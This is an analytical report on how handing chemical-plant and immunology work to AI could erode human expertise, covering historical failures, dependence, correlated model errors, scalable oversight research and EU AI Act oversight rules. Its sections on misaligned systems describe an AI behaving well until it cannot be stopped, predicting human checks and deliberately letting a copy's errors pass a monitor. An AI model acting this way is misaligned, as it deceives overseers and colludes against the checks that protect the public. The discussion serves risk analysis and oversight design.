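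Mistakes in both kinds of work usually show up quickly. A wrong division produces a bill that a customer disputes, and a bad translation often makes a program crash the first time someone runs it. But a security flaw can remain in a program for years before anyone exploits it, and companies pay specialists to look for such flaws.

These examples suggest that losing a skill is fairly safe when people have easy, independent checks, when some specialists keep the skill, and when errors are quick and visible. The harmful cases lacked at least one of these protections. The scurvy case lacked all of them once voyages became short. The Fogbank programme had lost its specialists but could test each batch, and this case caused the least harm. At Flixborough, staff could have run a strength test or phoned a suitable engineer but did neither, so a check protects people only if someone knows when it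 is needed.

Six hand-picked cases cannot prove that these features decide how much harm a loss does. Other losses could also fit the harmful pattern but remain hidden because nothing has failed yet. Still, the features are specific enough to apply to the work that AI is taking over.

### How AI's work in the two fields compares

The result depends much more on the task than on the field:

| Task for the AI | Cheap independent check? | Specialists available? | Quick, visible errors? |
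|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the level in a distillation column | Yes, gauges and laboratory samples | For now, operators who once worked the valves | Usually |
| Writing a reactor's hazard study | No | For now, experienced process engineers | No, a gap may appear only in an accident |
| Designing an antibody that binds its target | Yes, a routine binding test | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting a drug's rare or delayed harm | No, it takes huge trials or years of monitoring | For now, immunologists and drug reviewers | No |
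| Summarising side-effect reports | Partly, by rereading a sample | For now, but the FDA has lost many | No, an omission leaves no trace |

Forgetting how to design an antibody that binds seems fairly safe, much like forgetting long division, because a technician could still find out within days whether a design worked, even if chemists and immunologists could no longer produce one unaided. Forgetting column control is also fairly safe as long as the gauges and laboratory samples do not depend on the same AI, though an emergency may leave little time to use them.

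Hazard studies and predictions of rare harm are much closer to Longford and scurvy. They have no cheap check, and their errors can stay hidden for years, so specialists are the main protection left. A simple formula shows why losing specialists matters more for these tasks. Suppose routine checks catch an error with probability *c*, specialists catch it with probability *s*, and it shows itself before doing serious harm with probability *v*. If these chances are independent, the probability that the error gets through is:

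(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *v*)

Suppose that for an antibody's binding, *c* is 0.9, *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.8. The chance that an error gets through is then 1%, or 2% without the specialists. For a hazard study, suppose *c* and *v* are both 0.1 and *s* is still 0.5. The chance is then about 40%, or 81% without the specialists. Losing the specialists doubles the risk in both cases, but in the hazard study about 40 more errors in every hundred get through.

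The numbers are invented, and the chances are not really independent. Specialists also design the routine checks and decide when to use them, as the heparin investigators did, so losing the specialists would eventually lower *c* too. The easy tasks are therefore somewhat less safe than calculated.

Almost every entry in the table's specialist column is "yes" or "for now". Both industries still have people who can do this work, so they are better placed than the NNSA was in 2000. Whether that lasts depends on whether the forecasts about lost practice and junior hiring are right, and the evidence for those forecasts is weaker than the evidence that some errors are hard to see.

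### Where the comparison breaks down

In all four historical cases, knowledge disappeared and no machine took over the work that depended on it. Nobody did the works engineer's job properly at Flixborough, and an AI might have done it well. The manufacturer's guide was explicit, so an AI that reviewed every modification could have pointed out that the planned pipe broke its rules. At Longford, an AI could have told the operators the lowest safe temperature for the heat exchanger, if that figure was in the documents it could search. These cases are therefore poor evidence that handing work to a capable AI makes accidents more likely in the short run, and they suggest it could prevent some.

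The same competence could delay the discovery that human expertise had been lost. The gap at Flixborough lasted less than six months, and the one at Longford about six years. Both ended because the missing knowledge became necessary. If an AI supplies the knowledge whenever someone needs it, nobody finds out whether people could still supply it themselves. Steamships similarly hid the failure of the juice by protecting sailors on most voyages. People would discover that the human check no longer worked only after the AI failed or met a problem outside its abilities.

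Recovery might also be harder if every company had handed the same work to AI, because there might be no outside experts to call. After each of these failures, investigators could draw on experts elsewhere who had kept their skills. According to Clarke, the technical team at Longford included specialists from many organisations and countries.

AI could also preserve knowledge that people would otherwise lose. At Los Alamos, a tool called Terrier lets researchers ask questions of more than two million documents from eight decades of weapons work. Most of the people who wrote them have left. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) reports an estimate that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's collection. Terrier answers with results from the documents instead of a general reply, so a researcher can read the original and judge it.

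Good records help. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), Jason Kritter, who heads the lab's data division, describes how workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed weapons plant in Colorado, documented every process in detail. Staff still use those records to make better decisions. The makers of Fogbank left few records, and their successors spent years working out what they had done.

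But Kritter also writes of lessons that "can't be found in manuals or databases". Los Alamos National Laboratory films its experienced staff before they leave, to record what exists only in their heads. An AI could make those interviews searchable and perhaps suggest better questions. It would have helped less with Fogbank, because an interviewer in 1989 could have spoken to every worker in the factory without hearing about the impurity. People found out that the impurity mattered by making the material again, testing it and working out why it was wrong.

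## How dependence could become irreversible and end in catastrophe

Losing expertise is far more dangerous when people need the product continuously and cannot stop using the AI that makes it. The people who had to make Fogbank again had time to work out what had gone wrong, but a city cannot wait eight years for the chemical that disinfects its water.

### From reliance to dependence

A company relies on AI if it uses AI every day, and depends on AI if stopping would halt production for longer than its customers could bear. At Yokkaichi, operators could probably go back to working two valves by hand. Returning to manual control would be much harder in a plant designed around AI. Its engineers might leave out the storage tanks that give people time to react, design the process to run closer to its limits and build a control room for two operators instead of eight. Even highly skilled people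 could not run such a plant by hand until the company had rebuilt part of it.

Procedures can change in the same way. If AI helps companies submit ten times as many safety studies, a regulator that uses AI to read them cannot simply return to reading them all itself.

Competition makes it expensive for a company to keep the staff it would need to stop relying on AI. Suppose a company sells a chemical for $400 a tonne and makes a profit of $20 a tonne, after spending $12 a tonne on staff who can run the plant without AI. A rival with no such staff can cut its price by $12 and still make $20. If the first company matches that price, its profit falls to $8. A law requiring every producer to keep trained staff would solve this problem among domestic producers, but imports from countries without such a law would still be cheaper.

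The number of experts may also start to fall before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If students avoid process engineering for this reason, the profession will have fewer engineers ten years later, even if the forecast about AI was wrong.

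### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make the much broader argument that the economy, culture and government serve people fairly well today partly because these systems cannot function without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages on things people want, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to cooperate.

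If AI did most of this work, wages would shrink and what people want would have less effect on what companies produce. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, much like some governments funded mainly by oil revenue. Even if no AI seized power, people could eventually lose so much influence that the economy stopped maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive.

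Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might not step in, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. If the state did support everyone with money from AI, people would depend on its goodwill while having less power over it.

The same reasoning applies on a small scale to a chemical plant. When operators asked to stop the AI during the Yokkaichi trial, stopping it turned out to be unnecessary. But people who can question or refuse an instruction are an informal safeguard, and a plant without operators would lose it even if its written safety rules stayed the same.

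Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios like this one because every feedback in them makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens, just as worried depositors can ruin a healthy bank. Their resistance could slow the process, reverse it or send different countries in different directions.

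Authorities tightened tests or rules after the heparin, TGN1412 and Longford cases, which partly supports him, but in all three the harm was sudden and obvious. People who protest against AI because it threatens their jobs may do little to preserve a rare skill such as judging a reactor's cooling system. Neither paper measures how strong the pressures or the resistance would be, so the disagreement remains open.

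### Industries that stop serving people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a more extreme outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies first use AI to help their managers and later to replace them. Companies that hold back lose business. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they no longer need any human workers or suppliers.

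The firms also sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are too "intertwined with our basic needs" for anyone to stop them. The firms then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water. Critch tells several versions in which different jobs disappear first, but they all end the same way because competition keeps pushing companies towards faster production.

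Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, calls this process "industrial dehumanization". He separates a machine economy, which includes mining, materials and manufacturing, from a human economy, which includes health care, farming and education. Industrial chemistry would belong mostly to the machine economy and immunology to the human economy. Chemical plants might run better than ever while making less and less of what people need, and vaccine production might shrink. Expertise alone would not prevent this, because a country could have plenty of chemists who understand water treatment but no factory that still makes the chemicals.

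Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity dies out through such a gradual handover, on top of a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first very capable systems. These are personal judgements, and other estimates are far lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

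It is also unclear why the automated firms' human shareholders, who need drinking water like everyone else, would let the process continue if the AI systems obey their owners. Critch answers that between 1% and 10% of people would accept humanity being replaced, and that they would grow more powerful as the process went on. His evidence is mainly his conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, who are not typical of the people who own companies or run governments. Most owners and government leaders would have strong reasons to stop the process if they understood it in time.

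Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, so that those industries have the money and influence to defend human interests. He co-founded a health care company that uses AI, so the proposal also suits his business. He does not explain how these industries would keep their influence if the machine economy became many times larger.

### Decline through mediocre AI

Society could also decline with AI that is only cheap and seems good enough. In a 2019 forum post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make society better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Bales (2025) adds in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that companies may have reason to use AI even where it makes more mistakes than people, because it costs less.

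If a chemical company judges AI by how many hazard studies are finished on time, which is easy to count, it may replace its engineers with something worse and believe that it has improved, because it cannot count the hazards that nobody noticed.

The damage could be hard to see. Suppose an industry has 20 serious accidents a year and poor hazard studies raise that rate by 3% annually. The rate would double in about 23 years, but the first year's increase would be less than one accident, and chance typically moves the yearly total by four or five. Each accident would also have its own immediate cause, such as a leaking valve, so investigators might never connect it to the loss of engineers.

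This scenario is easier to believe than Critch's because it does not require a great leap in AI's abilities. It is also less likely to end in catastrophe, because a company that noticed the decline could buy better AI or hire people again. The greater danger is that a society already short of experts would cope badly with a sudden failure.

### How long the stocks last

An interruption in production leads to a shortage if

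*R* > *S*

where *R* is the time needed to restore production and *S* is the time that stocks last.

In a hypothetical region, every producer of a water-treatment chemical uses the same AI service to run its plants. When the service stops, the region has a 21-day supply of the chemical. The producers need 90 days to find and train operators, test the equipment and restart production by hand, so the region goes without the chemical for 69 days.

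Production can restart as soon as either the AI returns or people take over, so *R* is the shorter of those two times. If the service came back after three days, nobody would run short, however unskilled the operators had become. Computer services usually come back within hours or days, so the loss of manual skill would matter only in an unusually long outage.

Having several suppliers also helps. Suppose the plants are divided equally among several AI services, only one service fails, and the other plants keep producing at their normal rate. The 21-day stock then has to replace only the missing share:

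| AI services | Production lost | Days the stock lasts | Days of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 21 | 69 |
| 2 | 50% | 42 | 48 |
| 3 | 33% | 63 | 27 |
| 4 | 25% | 84 | 6 |
| 5 | 20% | 105 | 0 |

With more than one service, the shortage would also be only partial. With three, waterworks would still receive two-thirds of their normal supply during the last 27 days.

The region could avoid a shortage by storing 90 days' supply, but some chemicals do not keep well. Sodium hypochlorite slowly loses strength, especially in warm weather. Some waterworks could switch to another disinfectant or to ultraviolet light, and households could boil their water. Sixty-nine days without the chemical would be a serious emergency, but it might not kill large numbers of people unless other things failed too, such as the electricity or gas needed to boil water.

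A halt in vaccine production would cause harm more slowly. Clinics would first use up their stocks, and outbreaks would follow as the number of unprotected children grew. Governments would have longer to respond, but restarting production might also take longer, because manufacturers have to show that new batches match the old ones.

### If the AI becomes unavailable

An AI service could stop if its supplier went bankrupt, a cyberattack disabled it or a government blocked its export. The outage would be catastrophic only if it outlasted existing stocks and affected most producers at once, and those producers had no staff who could take over. Other countries would also have to be unable or unwilling to send supplies.

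A plant's safety instrumented system makes an explosion much less likely, but it does not prevent a shortage, because a plant that has shut down safely produces nothing.

If an AI supplier disappeared, how long its system kept working would depend largely on where the system runs. According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa's FKDPP controller runs on computers inside the plant. It could therefore probably keep working for some time without Yokogawa, although nobody would update it. A system that runs in a distant data centre could stop at once.

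A second supplier is useful only if a plant can switch to it quickly. A plant that had to train a new model for each unit, as with FKDPP, could not. Two competing products may also run in the same data centre or use the same underlying model, in which case they would count as one service in the table.

Staff who regularly ran the plant without AI would prevent most of the harm from an outage, whatever its cause. An outage is the easiest danger for companies to prepare for, because they know in advance what they would need to be able to do.

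### If one error spreads through many companies

Companies that use the same model can all make the same mistake. Bales notes that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause larger accidents, if one failure can bring down a whole system. Suppose 100 companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of making a serious design error. On average, two will make one each year. If they all switch to a model with a 1% chance a year of a flaw that affects every design, the average falls to one, but all 100 errors will happen in the same year, about once a century.

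Such a flaw can also be hard to recognise. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when AI systems built on the same model fail together, the result can look like genuine agreement. If a drug company, its contractor and the regulator use such systems, and all three systems predict that an ingredient is safe, a reviewer may count this as three pieces of evidence when there is only one.

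A shared error would become a catastrophe only if it affected products that very many people use, got past every test that does not depend on the model and stayed hidden until most people had been exposed. In immunology, this might happen if many vaccines shared a new ingredient that caused a rare or slow injury. Clinical trials would stop an ingredient that often made people ill within weeks. Regulators could also limit the damage by allowing the ingredient in one vaccine years before allowing it in others.

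In chemical plants, a shared control error would usually show up sooner, in a gauge reading, a laboratory sample or an automatic shutdown. Companies rarely have identical plants, so the same flawed advice might ruin a product at one site and have no effect at another. A catastrophe is more likely if many companies install the same update on the same day, because they could not learn of the first failure in time to prevent their own.

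Managers and ministers who knew about the error might still keep using the model if switching it off would cause a 69-day shortage. They would have to compare the harm from the error with the harm from the shortage, and they would need experts to estimate both.

### If a misaligned system hides what it does

A misaligned system could exploit people's inability to check its work. It might perform well for years, because good results would lead people to give it more control, and behave differently only once they could no longer stop it. A long record of safe operation would then be poor evidence that the system could be trusted, since a system waiting for that point would produce the same record as a trustworthy one.

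For dependence to end in catastrophe, many things would have to go wrong together. The system would need harmful aims that its developers had missed during training and testing. It would need enough control over real equipment or products to do serious damage, and it would have to predict which checks people would make. Independent safety equipment would have to fail or be irrelevant to the harm. To cause a worldwide catastrophe, the system would also have to act in many places, or copies of it would have to act in similar ways, without any of them being caught early.

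People can block several of these steps without understanding the system's reasoning. A company can give the system control of two valves instead of the whole plant, and keep the shutdown equipment on a network it cannot reach. Inspectors can take samples at unplanned times and send them to an outside laboratory. These measures are less useful against harm that no existing test would detect.

Dependence makes a misaligned system more dangerous, even after someone discovers the misalignment. In Critch's story, people eventually understand what is happening but cannot shut the companies down without losing what they need to survive. In the hypothetical region, an official who wanted to switch off a suspicious system would have to find another source of the chemical within 21 days. The prospect of a shortage would be enough to make people hesitate, even if the system threatened no one.

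### Why smaller failures may come first

Sceptics can reasonably expect people to correct these problems before they become global, partly because countries are rivals. Bales assumes in the polycrisis model that several governments and corporations will remain strong enough to limit one another's power. A government that distrusts its rivals has good reason to keep its own chemical plants, vaccine makers and AI suppliers, so a failure in one country need not spread to the others. But rivalry also encourages governments to adopt AI quickly, and when a country has a shortage, its neighbours may have stopped exporting.

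Another reason is that small failures are usually much more common than large ones. Suppose a share *g* of failures would be global, and people respond to each smaller failure with a full repair with probability *r*. The chance that a global failure happens before the repair is:

*g* / (*g* + *r*(1 − *g*))

If one failure in 100 would be global and people make the repair after half of the smaller ones, the chance that a global failure comes before the repair is about 2%. If they make it after only one in 20, the chance rises to about 17%. The numbers are invented and a real repair is rarely complete, but they show why the sceptics' argument depends on expertise. The repair rate, *r*, falls when fewer people can find the cause of a failure. After the heparin deaths, for example, outside scientists had to identify the contaminant before anyone could write a better test.

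Smaller failures also provide no warning of harm that develops slowly and everywhere at once. A vaccine injury that took ten years to appear could affect people in every country before doctors had seen a case. Such an injury would have to be serious and common to cause a catastrophe, and nothing in the history of these two fields suggests this is likely.

### How specialists rank overreliance

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The survey had three rounds, and after each of the first two, the specialists saw one another's anonymous answers and could change their own (the Delphi method).

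"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th out of 24 risks by expected severity, but eighth when the specialists each chose the three risks that concerned them most. The rankings may differ partly because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a top concern. One specialist who chose overreliance wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it very hard to reverse.

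The low severity ranking is only weak evidence against the argument. The survey's definition of overreliance covers emotional attachment to chatbots and unsafe use in a medical emergency, but not whether an industry could still operate without AI. Another category, loss of human agency, comes closer because it includes people who hand over key decisions and lose mental abilities. Five years is also too short for most of the process, since a fall in the number of trainees might not reduce the number of experts for ten years.

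The specialists gave all 24 risks, including those near the bottom of the list, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took practical steps against them. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe. A long industrial outage could therefore qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do.

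The surveyed specialists also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, at 4 on a scale of 5. They generally gave manufacturing 2 or 3 across the different risks, which Saeri and colleagues link to its lower use of AI. Those ratings could rise if more chemical plants let AI control their valves.

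## Whether AI can check AI

The main reply to the argument is that people don't need to keep the expertise to check AI's work if other AI systems can check it. A company could have one system design a vaccine and another look for flaws in it, at far lower cost than a team of immunologists. This is part of research on *scalable oversight*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the search for ways to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The supervisor can be a person or a less capable AI.

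### How a weak judge can supervise a strong system

Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. A judge who could not design a reactor may still be able to confirm a specific complaint, for example that the design assumes cooling water at 15°C when the local river reaches 25°C in summer.

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

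Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate in which no system had to defend an assigned answer. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict automatically.

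In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to trust the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests that a judge needs enough skill to verify what a critic says. A plant manager who has forgotten most of their chemistry might see that the AI critic objects but be unable to tell whether the objection is right.

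Weak judges may do better if the AI systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. It cannot help when both systems start with the same wrong answer, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

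A larger gap in ability also makes supervision harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Their own tasks were unusually easy to check, because a critic who doubts a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. If the critic instead suspects that a vaccine causes an injury that develops slowly, there may be no comparable test to show the judge.

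### AI reviews of scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about chemistry and biology. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised.

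The study is good evidence that AI critiques can improve scientific checking, and stronger models are now available. The comparison probably favors the AI somewhat, because each AI reviewer was limited to five criticisms per paper and could leave out its weaker ones, while human reviewers made about nine on average.

The AI reviewers' most common mistakes came from not knowing how a subfield works, losing track of material in long papers and exaggerating minor problems. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI adds less to the first than a second person would. The researchers needed 45 specialists to find out which criticisms were right.

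### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics is the best case for letting machines check AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the answers to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof came with a version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Other AI proofs of major theorems that year also had machine-checked versions.

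A proof in Lean is a long series of steps in a formal language. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid step no matter how the AI found the proof, even if the AI was trying to deceive people. Specialists can read the whole kernel and independently write a second one to check its results.

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Suppose engineers want proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and they write the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof checker would rightly accept the proof, but the program would be useless, because the engineers forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Reading a theorem and its definitions usually takes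 far less work than checking the proof, but the reader has to understand the subject.

### What a specification leaves out

To prove a vaccine safe in the same way, researchers would need an exact definition of safety and a complete set of rules for how human bodies respond to the vaccine. They have only partial specifications, such as the minimum amount of live virus in a dose or the maximum amount of an impurity. A computer can easily compare an assay result with these limits, but the antibody in the TGN1412 trial met its specification and still made six men critically ill.

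Chemistry has stronger partial specifications, because some physical laws apply to every process. One is the *mass balance*: whatever goes into a process must come out or stay inside. Manufacturers make sodium hypochlorite by this reaction:

Cl₂ + 2 NaOH → NaOCl + NaCl + H₂O

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can work out from the atomic masses that 71 kg of chlorine produces at most 74.5 kg of sodium hypochlorite, and can reject an AI's design that is supposed to produce 80 kg. Comparing the mass going in with the mass coming out would not reveal bromate at 10 milligrams per litre, however, because the error of flow meters accurate to 1% is about a thousand times larger.

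An energy balance gives a similar check on a reactor. If the cooling fails and no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

Δ*T* = *q* / *c*

where *q* is the heat the reaction releases per kilogram of mixture and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. With *q* = 300 kJ and *c* = 2 kJ, the mixture warms by 150°C, so a reactor running at 80°C would reach 230°C. If the mixture decomposes violently at 200°C, the design needs another safeguard. The calculation takes one line, but somebody first has to find out that the mixture decomposes.

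An AI that designs a reactor could supply a machine-checked proof that the temperature never passes 200°C in a mathematical model of it. But no proof could establish that the model includes every reaction that happens in the real vessel. Experiments can test for a missing reaction once someone has thought of it, and a second AI, acting as a critic, might suggest it. A technician could then run the experiment without having to trust either AI, but a reaction that neither AI mentions would remain a danger.

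### Errors that two checkers share

How often two checkers miss the same error depends on how similar they are. If each misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. That rises to 5.5% if *r* is 0.5, and to 10% if they miss exactly the same errors. Even at *r* = 0.5, a second checker catches almost half of what the first one misses, so it is worth having. But a company that assumed independence would expect 10 errors in every thousand to get past both checkers, when 55 would.

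In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 openly available models to judge the same true and false claims, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors (*p* = 0.1), that correlation would let 3.25% past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation but barely changed how many false claims both models accepted.

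Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This could cancel much of the benefit of using better models as checkers. If the share of errors each checker misses, *p*, fell from 0.1 to 0.05 while the correlation between their misses, *r*, rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the share that both missed would only fall from 3.25% to 3.1%. These values of *r* are illustrative, and nobody has measured it for hazard studies or drug reviews.

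Adding more AI checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between nine models from seven families was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent. These results may not carry over to science, because the tasks involved interpreting short texts and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

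The correlation between pairs also does not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors and every pair misses 5.5% together. The share that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems. A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems. When models had to answer graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology in their own words, all of them failed on 12.7%, and no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those questions. AI judges graded the science answers, so the 12.7% figure depends on the judges' accuracy.

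A laboratory test is valuable partly because its result does not depend on the text the models were trained on. Human checkers are not fully independent of one another, since immunologists read the same textbooks and the specialists behind the TGN1412 trial all missed the same danger. But a company that replaces its last chemist with another AI may lose more independence than it would expect from comparing the chemist's accuracy with the AI's.

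These measurements cover only honest mistakes. A misaligned system might deliberately let another system's errors through, especially if both were copies of the same model, and accuracy tests that assume honest effort would not reveal this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

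### When to defer to a more accurate system

If an AI is right more often than any person, it may seem irrational to let people overrule it. The philosopher Benjamin Lange discusses this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). The main argument for it, the track-record argument, is that someone who mixes their own judgement with that of a more reliable source is usually less accurate than if they had followed the source alone.

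Suppose a company has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about safety. Its AI gets 5 wrong and its chemist gets 20 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If the company always sided with the chemist, it would make 20 errors instead of 5, so the track-record argument holds for that policy. But the company could instead run a laboratory test whenever the two disagreed. They would disagree on about 23 questions, and the tests would reveal 4 of the AI's 5 errors.

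Suppose the company replaces the chemist with a second AI that also gets only 5 questions wrong, and the two systems' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The AIs would disagree on only about five questions, which saves a lot of testing, but the tests would reveal fewer than half of the first AI's errors. The chemist finds more of them, despite being much less accurate, because the chemist makes different mistakes.

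Lange concludes that people should defer by default to an AI that has proved more reliable, except when the question lies outside the area where the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the AI probably did not consider. He argues that watching for these exceptions would keep experts engaged and so help preserve their skills.

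Lange's rule is sensible, but people need expertise to apply it. A plant manager without chemical training may not realise that a new catalyst has taken the process outside the conditions in which the AI was reliable. The rule also gives an employer no reason to pay for an expert who rarely finds an exception.

### Measuring accuracy without human experts

People need evidence that an AI system is more accurate than they are before they can rationally defer to it. Researchers now get much of this evidence by comparing AI answers with answers that people have worked out, but these answer keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer. Agreement between AI systems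 can therefore expose human errors, but someone still had to recheck the questions to find out whether the key was right.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves by marking shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models by marking right answers as wrong when they did not know the answers themselves, so the most capable system would be the hardest to assess this way.

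Agreement between checkers can be just as misleading. A common way to estimate how many errors two checkers have missed is to look at how much their findings overlap:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose a set of safety studies contains 1,000 errors, each of two checkers finds 900, and *r* is 0.5. Both checkers find 855 of the same errors, and together they find 945. The formula estimates the total at about 947, which suggests that they missed two errors when they missed 55. The method works only if the checkers make independent mistakes.

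Contradictions can reveal some of an AI system's errors even when no one knows the right answers. If a system accepts both "this mixture is stable at 150°C" and "this mixture is unstable at 150°C", it must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements to prove that models shared errors without knowing which statements were true. But the method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses cases where a system consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. In three of their datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while contradictions could prove only 2 to 11%.

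Real outcomes are a better measure. They arrive quickly for antibody binding but slowly for delayed injuries, and an AI's good record on binding would be weak evidence that it predicts injuries well.

Companies could also test an AI checker on old cases such as the contaminated heparin, but if the model was trained on published text, its training data probably included the outcomes. A fair test would need new faults that resemble real ones, and inventing them takes much of the same knowledge as finding them.

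## What oversight would need to keep

People still have to invent new faults to test an AI checker, settle disagreements between AI systems and take over if those systems stop working. They need skills they may no longer use in their daily work. Laws and industry standards already require human oversight of some AI systems, but most only require a company to appoint and train an overseer, and few require evidence that the overseer could still find an error.

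### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they behave oddly, override their output and stop them safely. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

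The Act therefore requires overseers to be competent, but neither article sets a test of competence or requires them to practise without the AI. An operator with a working stop button and a training certificate might satisfy an inspector without knowing when to stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems for the listed uses that are on the market before 2 December 2027 generally have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them later. The regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee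 that anyone reaches a particular level.

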